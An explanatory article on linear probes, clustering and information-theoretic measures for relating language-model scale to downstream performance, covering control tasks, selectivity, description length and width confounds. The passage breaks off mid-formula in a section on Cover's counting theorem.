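# Linear probes and cluster analysis for linking model scale to downstream performance

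## What probes, clusters, scale and downstream performance mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and output. Cluster analysis groups these activations without using labels. Researchers use both to find out what the activations reveal about an input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a photograph shows a dog.

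Larger networks usually do better on practical tasks, but task scores alone show little about what changed inside them. Researchers can probe or cluster the activations of networks of several sizes to see whether task-relevant information gets easier to read out as the networks grow. If it does, that may or may not explain the better performance, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in telling which.

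### Layers, representations and width

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters), and passes on a new list. Most language models that researchers probe today are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a separate list of numbers for each token at every layer.

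In a transformer, a layer adds to the list it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the lists after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's list separately.

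A representation is the list of numbers a model produces at one layer for one input, or for one token of it. The list is a vector, so it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. This number of dimensions is the width. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) feed a model a sentence such as "These dogs like to jump." and represent it as a single point, using the last hidden layer's vector for the closing full stop. In models of this type, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. Li and Kim use the same procedure for 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, and only the width of the vectors varies.

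Scale here means the number of parameters, unless training data or compute is named. A model family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer trained with a similar recipe. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family whose smallest model has 70 million parameters, 6 layers and a width of 512, and whose largest has 12 billion parameters, 36 layers and a width of 5,120. Width and depth generally increase with scale in this family, but not at every step. The models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters both have a width of 2,048, and the 1-billion model has fewer layers (16) than the 410-million one (24).

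A model's parameter count depends on whether it includes the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Without them, the "70M" model has fewer than 19 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when measuring model size for most analyses.

Freezing a model means holding all its weights fixed while something else trains on its representations. Probing always uses a frozen model, because if the weights could change during fitting, the probe would be measuring a model that the fitting had changed.

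### A ruler and a black-and-white photocopy

If a model had a width of only two, it would represent each sentence as two numbers, which we could plot as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the dots for grammatical sentences were blue and the others red, a linear probe would be a straight line that separates the two colours as well as possible. Training the probe means using some of the dots to position the line, and testing it means checking how often new dots fall on the correct side.

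The probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the representation, w holds one weight for each dimension and b is a constant. It predicts "blue" when the score is positive. If the blue dots are the ones more than five centimetres up the page, w = (0, 1) and b = −5 separate them, because the score is the height minus five. With 5,120 dimensions, the dividing line becomes a flat surface, but the arithmetic stays the same. For more than two classes, the probe computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. To predict a quantity such as a year, it outputs the score itself, which makes it a linear regression.

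A black-and-white photocopy of the sheet would lose the colours, but the dots might still form clusters, which are groups of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster, and different clustering algorithms use different ones. A common algorithm, k-means, requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters first. It places that many centres on the sheet, assigns each dot to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researcher brings the colours back only after clustering, to check whether the clusters match them.

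Linear probes and clustering can divide the same representations differently. Suppose that sentence representations, plotted in two dimensions, form two groups, with cooking on the left and football on the right, and that the grammatical sentences in each group lie higher than the ungrammatical ones. A linear probe for grammaticality can then separate the two labels perfectly with a horizontal line, while k-means with two clusters returns cooking and football. Both results are valid. A probe can use any direction along which the chosen label varies, even if that variation is small compared with everything else in the representation, whereas clustering picks up whatever differences dominate the distances between points.

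Clustering is the older of the two methods for studying a network's activations. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. He represented each word with an arbitrary code that contained no information about its grammar. When he clustered the network's internal activations, the groups corresponded to nouns and verbs, with smaller groups inside them such as animate nouns.

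### Where probing came from, and why people compare sizes

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the general idea of probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector for each word). The term "linear classifier probe" comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image network, without letting the classifiers' training change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. A probe can test a layer for any property that someone can label, including properties the network was not trained to predict.

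Alain and Bengio also dealt with a puzzle that matters a good deal for questions of scale. Information theory has a result, the data processing inequality, by which a layer can never hold more information about the input than the layer before it. If X is the input, Y an early layer computed from it and Z a later layer computed from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity tells about another. Why, then, should a probe ever do better on a later layer? Their answer uses a photograph of a lion. The raw file, printed as rows of hexadecimal codes, contains everything needed to establish that there is a lion in it. Someone standing on the savannah would still much rather have the picture. A probe measures how conveniently the layer presents the information, and convenience can rise while the total amount falls.

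A small and a large model that receive the same sentence start with the same information about it, and scale cannot add any. Scale can, however, change how simple a probe can be and still recover that information. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that in any deterministic model the input already fixes the activations, so researchers should study how existing information becomes represented, organised and perhaps used. Calling information "decodable" therefore requires stating both the kind of probe and the baseline. The probe must predict the information from the representation better than the baseline does, and a simple baseline is always guessing the most common label. Stricter baselines include control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary and the probe can succeed only by memorising.

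An early reason to compare model sizes was to learn how extra parameters help. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues trained transformers to predict images one pixel at a time, then tested how useful the models' representations were for recognising objects. They trained four sizes, from 76 million parameters (24 layers, width 512) to 6.8 billion (60 layers, width 3,072), and included the two smallest to see how capacity affects the quality of representations. Their largest model also learned from 100 million extra web images, so it differs from the others in more than size. Pythia avoids this problem because its developers, including the research group EleutherAI, trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order. This leaves fewer rival explanations when two sizes give different probe scores.

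More recently the motive has become practical. Companies that run language models use probes as monitors that need little compute, for example to flag harmful requests as they arrive. Wu and Wei (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that every new model needs a new probe, and nobody can predict how well it will work or how many labelled examples it will need. A dependable relation between model size and probe quality would let a safety team plan. Of the five earlier probe studies that Wu and Wei compare with their own, three looked at more than one size of a model, and none fitted a law and tested it on sizes not used in the fit.

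### Three meanings of downstream performance

Developers first train a large model on a general task, such as predicting the next word. This phase is called pretraining. A downstream task is one that someone wants the model to do afterwards, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. At least three numbers could count as the model's performance on that task.

Downstream performance can mean the accuracy of a classifier trained on a model's frozen features. The researcher runs the task's inputs, such as reviews, through the frozen model, collects the representations and trains a small classifier on them. If that classifier is linear, it is a linear probe, and its accuracy is a probe score. So when both scores come from the same task and the same kind of classifier, the claim that probe scores predict downstream performance is nearly trivial, because the two scores are the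 same measurement. The claim is informative only if the probe's task differs from the downstream task or if researchers measure downstream performance in another way.

Fine-tuning gives a different number. The researcher adds a small classifier to the model and continues training on labelled reviews, and all the model's own weights may change. Variants that need less compute adjust only some of them. The representations a probe would have read are only the starting point, and fine-tuning may quickly reorganise features that looked poor when frozen. Chen and colleagues add that one model may beat another after fine-tuning because its architecture suits the task better, even if pretraining gave it no advantage. They consider linear probes useful partly because they help to separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

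To get the last number, the researcher puts the review in a prompt and scores the model's answer, without training anything. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made this way of testing familiar. The paper distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests by how many worked examples the prompt contains, and the model's weights don't change in any of them. Of the three numbers, this one is closest to what a chatbot user experiences. It also depends on how the prompt is worded, while the other two need not.

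"The model's own answers" can mean two things, as in the dispute over grammar that Li and Kim review. A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", or ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical and count how often it answers yes. Critics of the first method object that probability also depends on word frequency, sentence length and plausibility. The second method requires the model to answer a question about a sentence, which is a different ability from distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A probe on the representations adds a third measurement, and the three may not rank a set of models in the same order.

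### The chain of claims in a scale study

The 'conclusion that a larger model performs better because it represents the task better' rests on three claims: that model size changes what a probe can decode, that what a probe can decode tracks performance, and that the model uses this information. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Evidence that model size changes what is decodable comes from comparing probe scores across several sizes, preferably within one model family, with the same labels and test examples. But the probe also grows with the model's width. A two-class probe has ten times as many weights at a width of 5,120 as at 512, so some of any difference in scores may come from the probe. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) also points out that high probe accuracy does not by itself show that the model acquired the relevant representation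 in pretraining. Networks with random weights can also yield features that a probe can use, so researchers probe them for comparison.

Testing whether decodability tracks performance requires measuring performance separately, in one of the senses above, on the same models. A correlation across sizes is weak support, because almost everything rises with size within a model family, including the electricity needed to run the models. Better evidence comes from comparing models of equal size that have different probe scores, or from checking whether performance follows probe score or size in models that depart from the general trend. Belinkov's review cites some studies that found a mismatch between probe and model performance and others that found the two aligned, so neither result can be assumed.

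Probes are least able to support the claim that a model uses the information they decode. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately. The probe's score does not show what the model's later layers do with the same vector. Barez and colleagues note that a representation may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. For example, the approximate date of a text might be easy to decode from a language model's activations even though the model's answers to questions about that text do not depend on the date. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by altering or removing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

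How many of the three claims a study needs to establish depends on its purpose. A safety team that wants to detect harmful requests needs only the first, because a detector works if the information is decodable, whether or not the model uses it. A study that aims to explain why the larger model gives better answers needs all three.

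## Training a linear probe and checking it on one model

A comparison of many model sizes starts with fitting a linear probe to one model's activations. This takes little compute, and the probe often scores well. The score is harder to explain, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model computed. Single words in the input may be enough to predict the label, or the probe may have enough weights to memorise the answers.

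### Labels, activations and data splits

In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues trained probes to detect abstract concepts such as ambition. They first defined the concept, then had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair copy the structure of the same passage from an old book, but one expresses ambition ("I aim to reach a million followers this year") and the other does not ("I need the followers to see this"). The researchers then relabelled every text with a separate GPT-4o prompt, which they had refined until it matched human labels more than 90% of the time. They kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left 11,854 examples. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with GPT-4o, and some of the probes' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

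The probe takes a single vector per text, usually the last token's or the average over all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the average gave higher accuracy in most layers, but averaging failed on longer texts. In 32-sentence stories written to include only two sentences expressing ambition, the last-token probe's output rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards, while the running average diluted them until the pattern disappeared.

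Using the last token's vector can also cause problems. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." When they took the vector of the final word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. They avoided this by using the full stop's vector.

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reason through small grid mazes. A probe then predicted from one token's vector which of four moves the model would make if it stopped reasoning there. Linear probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.655 at random tokens and 0.800 at tokens where a label-free readout of the activations gave high probability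 to direction words. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20.

Researchers then split the examples, often 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They fit the probe on the training data, choose its settings on the validation data and score it once on the test data. Examples that share material, such as the two texts of an ambition pair, need to stay in the same set. Dimofte and colleagues split by chain of reasoning, so that no chain supplied both training and test tokens.

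### Choosing the layer

The standard way to find a good layer is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score would inflate the reported accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 90% and the test set has 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent measurements would be about two points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because probes at different layers share test examples, but the differences between layers are also small. In the maze study, the best layer beat a layer two steps away by less than two points.

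Some researchers skip the layer search and use a middle layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) supports this for truth, since its probes peaked in the middle layers of every model tested. Ambition in Llama-3-8B is a mild counterexample, since last-token probes reached 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. A middle layer is a reasonable default when a search is impractical, but it may not be the best layer for a new label.

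### Two formulas for the probe

Most probes use logistic regression. If hᵢ is the representation of example i and yᵢ is its label (1 or 0), the probe assigns label 1 the probability

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises low probabilities for the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty, called regularisation, matters at realistic widths because a flat surface can separate almost any labelling of the training data, even a random one, when there are no more examples than dimensions. The researcher picks λ on the validation data or fixes it in advance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, subtracts the mean from the activations, drops b and trains for 1,000 steps with a weight-decay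 setting of 0.1.

Marks and Tegmark propose a probe that needs no training loop. Their mass-mean probe takes the mean representation of each class and uses the difference as its direction:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

They also give a corrected version for test data from the same distribution as the training data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations around their class means, which measures how the points spread within each class. Multiplying by its inverse makes the probe give less weight to directions in which the points vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. This is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936.

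The formulas can give different directions even on six points. Suppose three true statements lie at (4, 3), (−1, −2) and (3, −1), and three false ones at (−4, −3), (1, 2) and (−3, 1). The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (4, 0) and the score is 4x. By symmetry, b is zero for all the probes. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty approaches (1, −1), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

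| Point | Label | Mass-mean: 4x | Corrected mass-mean: 2.24x − 1.76y | Logistic regression, weak penalty: proportional to x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | true | 16 | 3.68 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | true | −4 | 1.28 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | true | 12 | 8.48 | 4 |
| (−4, −3) | false | −16 | −3.68 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | false | 4 | −1.28 | −1 |
| (−3, 1) | false | −12 | −8.48 | −4 |

The plain mass-mean probe gets two of the six wrong, and the other two probes get all six right. Strengthening the penalty on logistic regression would gradually turn its direction towards (1, 0), the mass-mean direction. When the weights are close to zero, every example gets nearly the same probability, so fitting the data moves w along the difference between the class means. λ therefore affects both the probe's direction and how well it generalises.

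The mass-mean probe may have the better direction even though it is less accurate. Suppose that sentence length moves the points along the diagonal and is unrelated to truth. Changing a statement from false to true then moves its point four units to the right on average, and the mass-mean probe recovers exactly that movement. Logistic regression tilts away from it to cancel the effect of length, which improves detection on these data but gives a worse estimate of how the model represents truth. This argument depends on length and truth being unrelated in the dataset. If the true statements were also longer, the difference in means would mix the two effects.

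On real models, mass-mean probes seem to lose only a little accuracy. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others, using the Llama 2 family. Mass-mean probes did about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models and worse in the 7-billion one. In seven of eight conditions, shifting activations along the mass-mean direction also changed the models' answers more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, which directly finds the widest gap, were the most accurate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes the support vector machine and the mass-mean probe as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression as "statistics-based". The example above suggests that this distinction isn't sharp, since weakly penalised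 logistic regression also converges to the widest gap.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Suppose one coordinate of a representation records whether a sentence's subject is plural and another records whether its verb is, each as +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The sentence is grammatical when the two match. No straight line separates matches from mismatches, and the best logistic regression gives every sentence a one-half probability of being grammatical. A small neural network, usually an MLP, can learn to compare the coordinates and classify every sentence correctly, but the probe is then doing the comparison itself, using the two values the model supplied.

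The main argument for linear probes is that the less a probe can compute, the more its success reflects the representation. But a model may encode a property nonlinearly. A linear probe would then miss it, even though the model's later layers, which are nonlinear, could use it.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, use the difference between linear and nonlinear probes as a measurement. They probed 25 models, from older ones such as BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on annotated text in six languages. At each layer they tried to predict a word's lemma, which is its dictionary form (*walk* for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. When a tokeniser had split the word, they took the vector of its last piece. Their linear probe was a ridge regression, whose weights have an exact formula:

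W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds one representation per row, Y holds the labels as columns of zeros and ones, I is the identity matrix, and λ was 0.01. For comparison, they trained an MLP with 64 hidden units and, for inflection only, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Linear and MLP probes for inflection both scored roughly 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, except in Turkish, where they scored 0.85 to 0.92. The random forest did worse, at 0.65 to 0.90, although it is also nonlinear. The pattern was the same for models of all sizes, so larger models have very little room to improve on an inflection probe.

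The results for lemmas are less clear. Linear probes scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and lost accuracy with depth, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Li and Subramani conclude that later layers encode word identity in an increasingly nonlinear way, but their evidence conflicts. In one part of the paper, MLPs beat linear probes on lemmas, and in another, linear probes win by 0.2 to 0.5 in every model family and language compared. The MLP is also not strictly the more powerful probe here, because it has only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of possible lemmas, while a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional vector has no such bottleneck. Unless the MLP is large enough and well tuned, the difference in accuracy between it and a linear probe is weak evidence about how a model encodes something.

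Results elsewhere are mixed. MLPs did worse than linear probes in *How Context Shapes Truth*, but in the maze study they raised balanced accuracy from 0.800 to 0.857 at the chosen layer of GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.507 to 0.626 in a Qwen model. Dimofte and colleagues report both kinds of probe because the field has no consensus on how complex a probe should be. Reporting both seems to me the right default for anyone who doesn't already know how the model encodes the property.

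### Shuffled labels and smaller probes

One check that takes little compute is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and score it against the real test labels. When Abdelwahab and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer of all seven models they tested. Randomising the input tokens had the same effect. They conclude that the probes had not learned the concepts themselves.

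Training a probe on shuffled labels is more useful for measuring how high a score can get by chance than for checking whether the probe learned the task by itself. A researcher can estimate the chance scores by repeating the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, on many shuffles and looking at the spread of the results. Shuffled labels carry no information about the test labels, so any probe, however powerful, will average 50% on a balanced test set, even if it could learn the whole task by itself from the real labels.

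Shuffling labels is also more informative when it preserves a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they detected more than position.

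Another option is to give the probe fewer inputs. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations to their main directions of variation before fitting, with one probe weight per direction. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, ambition probes scored 74% with 20 weights, 78% with 40, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. A probe with 20 weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of examples, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the 74%. The remaining 17 points could come from finer detail in the representation or from the larger probe's extra capacity, and this test can't separate the two.

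### Untrained networks and word-only baselines

Probes can do surprisingly well on a layer that has not been trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word embeddings, with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had an untrained recurrent layer above them. They trained linear probes to tag each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech. The probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on the untrained layer, so training the recurrent layers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

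The task makes a large difference. When a probe had to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, accuracy was 79.9% on the untrained layer and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

Parts of speech are easy to predict from the untrained network because most words have a usual part of speech and the embeddings already identify the word. Word-only baselines measure how well a probe can do with this information alone. For ambition, a probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's token embeddings, taken before any layer has combined information across tokens, reached 87% accuracy. Much of what looks like detecting ambition is therefore possible from a bag of words, at least in texts of one to three sentences.

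In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues compared word representations with and without context in 11 languages. They measured the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, before and after giving a probe the word's representation. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and to 0.23 with multilingual BERT, whose vectors depend on the whole sentence. Context therefore removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages on this task, and in Turkish it was worse by 0.13 bits. When the probe predicted the type of grammatical link between two words, BERT did better in all 11 languages, but its largest gain was only 12.2%, in English.

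This affects which labels are useful for comparing model sizes. If single words are nearly enough to predict a label, a small model's probe will already score close to the maximum, and accuracy will stay nearly flat as model size increases, whatever the larger models have learned.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task that only the probe can learn. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. For example, "the" might always count as a verb and "dog" always as a number. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

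| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The five probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how well they can memorise. The large MLPs learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe reaches 71.2% on the arbitrary tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and makes the MLP far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to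 restrain such probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. With dropout, the selectivity of the two-hidden-layer MLP fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP was flexible enough to combine "proper noun" with "ends in -s" and so learn a distinction that was not in the representation.

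Selectivity changes the comparison between layers too. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but the second layer's selectivity is higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The untrained layer nearly matched the second layer on accuracy, but its selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe on that layer has to rely more on the model's representation of part of speech.

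Li and Subramani used the same check. They found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas, and they infer that models memorise lemmas and learn general rules for inflection. I think the lemma result is due to the task. A word almost always has the same lemma, and the control task also gives each word a fixed label, so accuracy on the two tasks was bound to be similar whatever the models had done.

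Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although learning a language involves plenty of it. They also argue that a control task is not much like language, because its ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the checks contradict each other. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but a comparison with randomly initialised models made it the most selective. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) had argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, but evidently this doesn't always hold in practice. Low selectivity is best read as a warning that the probe could have memorised its answers, not as proof that it did.

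### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is short when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob does not start with Alice's trained probe, so the message has to account for the probe too.

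In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. Take 100 examples with two classes. If 10 examples are enough for a probe to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 from then on, the message costs 10 + 90 × 0.152, or about 24 bits. If the probe needs 50 examples to get that far, the cost is about 58 bits. Both probes finish equally accurate.

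The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, which gives the code length of the weights. Weights that don't need precise values add little to this length.

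Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the two-hidden-layer MLP. Without any model, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

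At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative. Description length still distinguishes the two tasks, because the arbitrary tags take far more data to learn. The variational version gives the same result and also prunes unneeded hidden units. At layer 1 it kept 55 and 35 units in the two 1,000-unit hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary tags.

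Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The real task scored better by description length with all ten probe designs tested at layer 0, but by accuracy with only two. Changing the random seed alone reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but not their ranking by description length.

Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a second part-of-speech dataset, probe accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The variational and online codes sometimes disagree. For coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained second layer than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but the online code was shorter for the trained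 layer (55 against 65 kilobits). The online code is easier to add to an existing study because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training.

### Does a probe measure information at all?

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfectly controlled probe. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount that a representation R reveals about a label T. A probe gives a lower bound on it:

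I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. There is also no meaningful difference between the representation containing the structure and the probe learning the task, because both amount to the same information.

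The trouble comes with the value being estimated. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle someone could work back from the vectors to the sentence S. By the data processing inequality, neither the step from sentence to vectors nor the step back can add information about the label:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are, and the representation holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on the model being BERT or being trained. With perfect probes, the smallest and largest models in a family would therefore get identical scores, which could not show any effect of scale.

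Pimentel and colleagues accept that representations may still differ, as Alain and Bengio argued, in how easily one can extract the information. They knew of no rigorous definition of this, with one possible exception, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Xu and colleagues start from intercepted messages in cipher. By the standard definition, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else they are useless. Their measure therefore includes the reader. It fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and asks how much the best member of that family gains from seeing X:

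I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, −log f[x](y), that any predictor f in V can achieve. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without access to X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) becomes ordinary mutual information, and the objection of Pimentel and colleagues applies in full.

With a restricted family, computation can create usable information. In the example of subjects and verbs, the two coordinates determine whether a sentence is grammatical, so the mutual information is one bit. The best logistic regression predicts a probability of one half for every sentence, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer compares the coordinates and writes the result to a separate coordinate, the linearly usable information rises to one bit, although the network has received no new information about the sentence.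 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same contrast for representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

I think this reply succeeds, but it has limitations. Subtracting a linear probe's test loss from the loss of always predicting the base rates gives an estimate of the linearly usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates are reliable when the family of decoders is simple enough for the number of examples. But the result depends on the family as well as the representation, so a different family could rank two layers or two models differently. The definition also uses the best predictor in the family without accounting for how many examples it takes to find it, which description length does account for. The linear family is also larger for a wider model.

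## Making probe scores comparable across model sizes

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the representation, so wider models get larger probes. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the width is 896 in the 0.5-billion-parameter (0.5B) model and 3,584 in the 7B model, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Larger models also tend to have more layers, so a researcher who keeps only the best layer has more chances of getting a high score by luck. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 24 layers for the 0.5B model and 80 for the 72B model. Either difference can change the score even if the larger model's representations are no better.

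### How much a wider probe can memorise

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat surface can separate. It already appears in Cover's *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), which credits several earlier authors. Of the 2ⁿ ways to give n points two labels, the number that a surface can separate perfectly is

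C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

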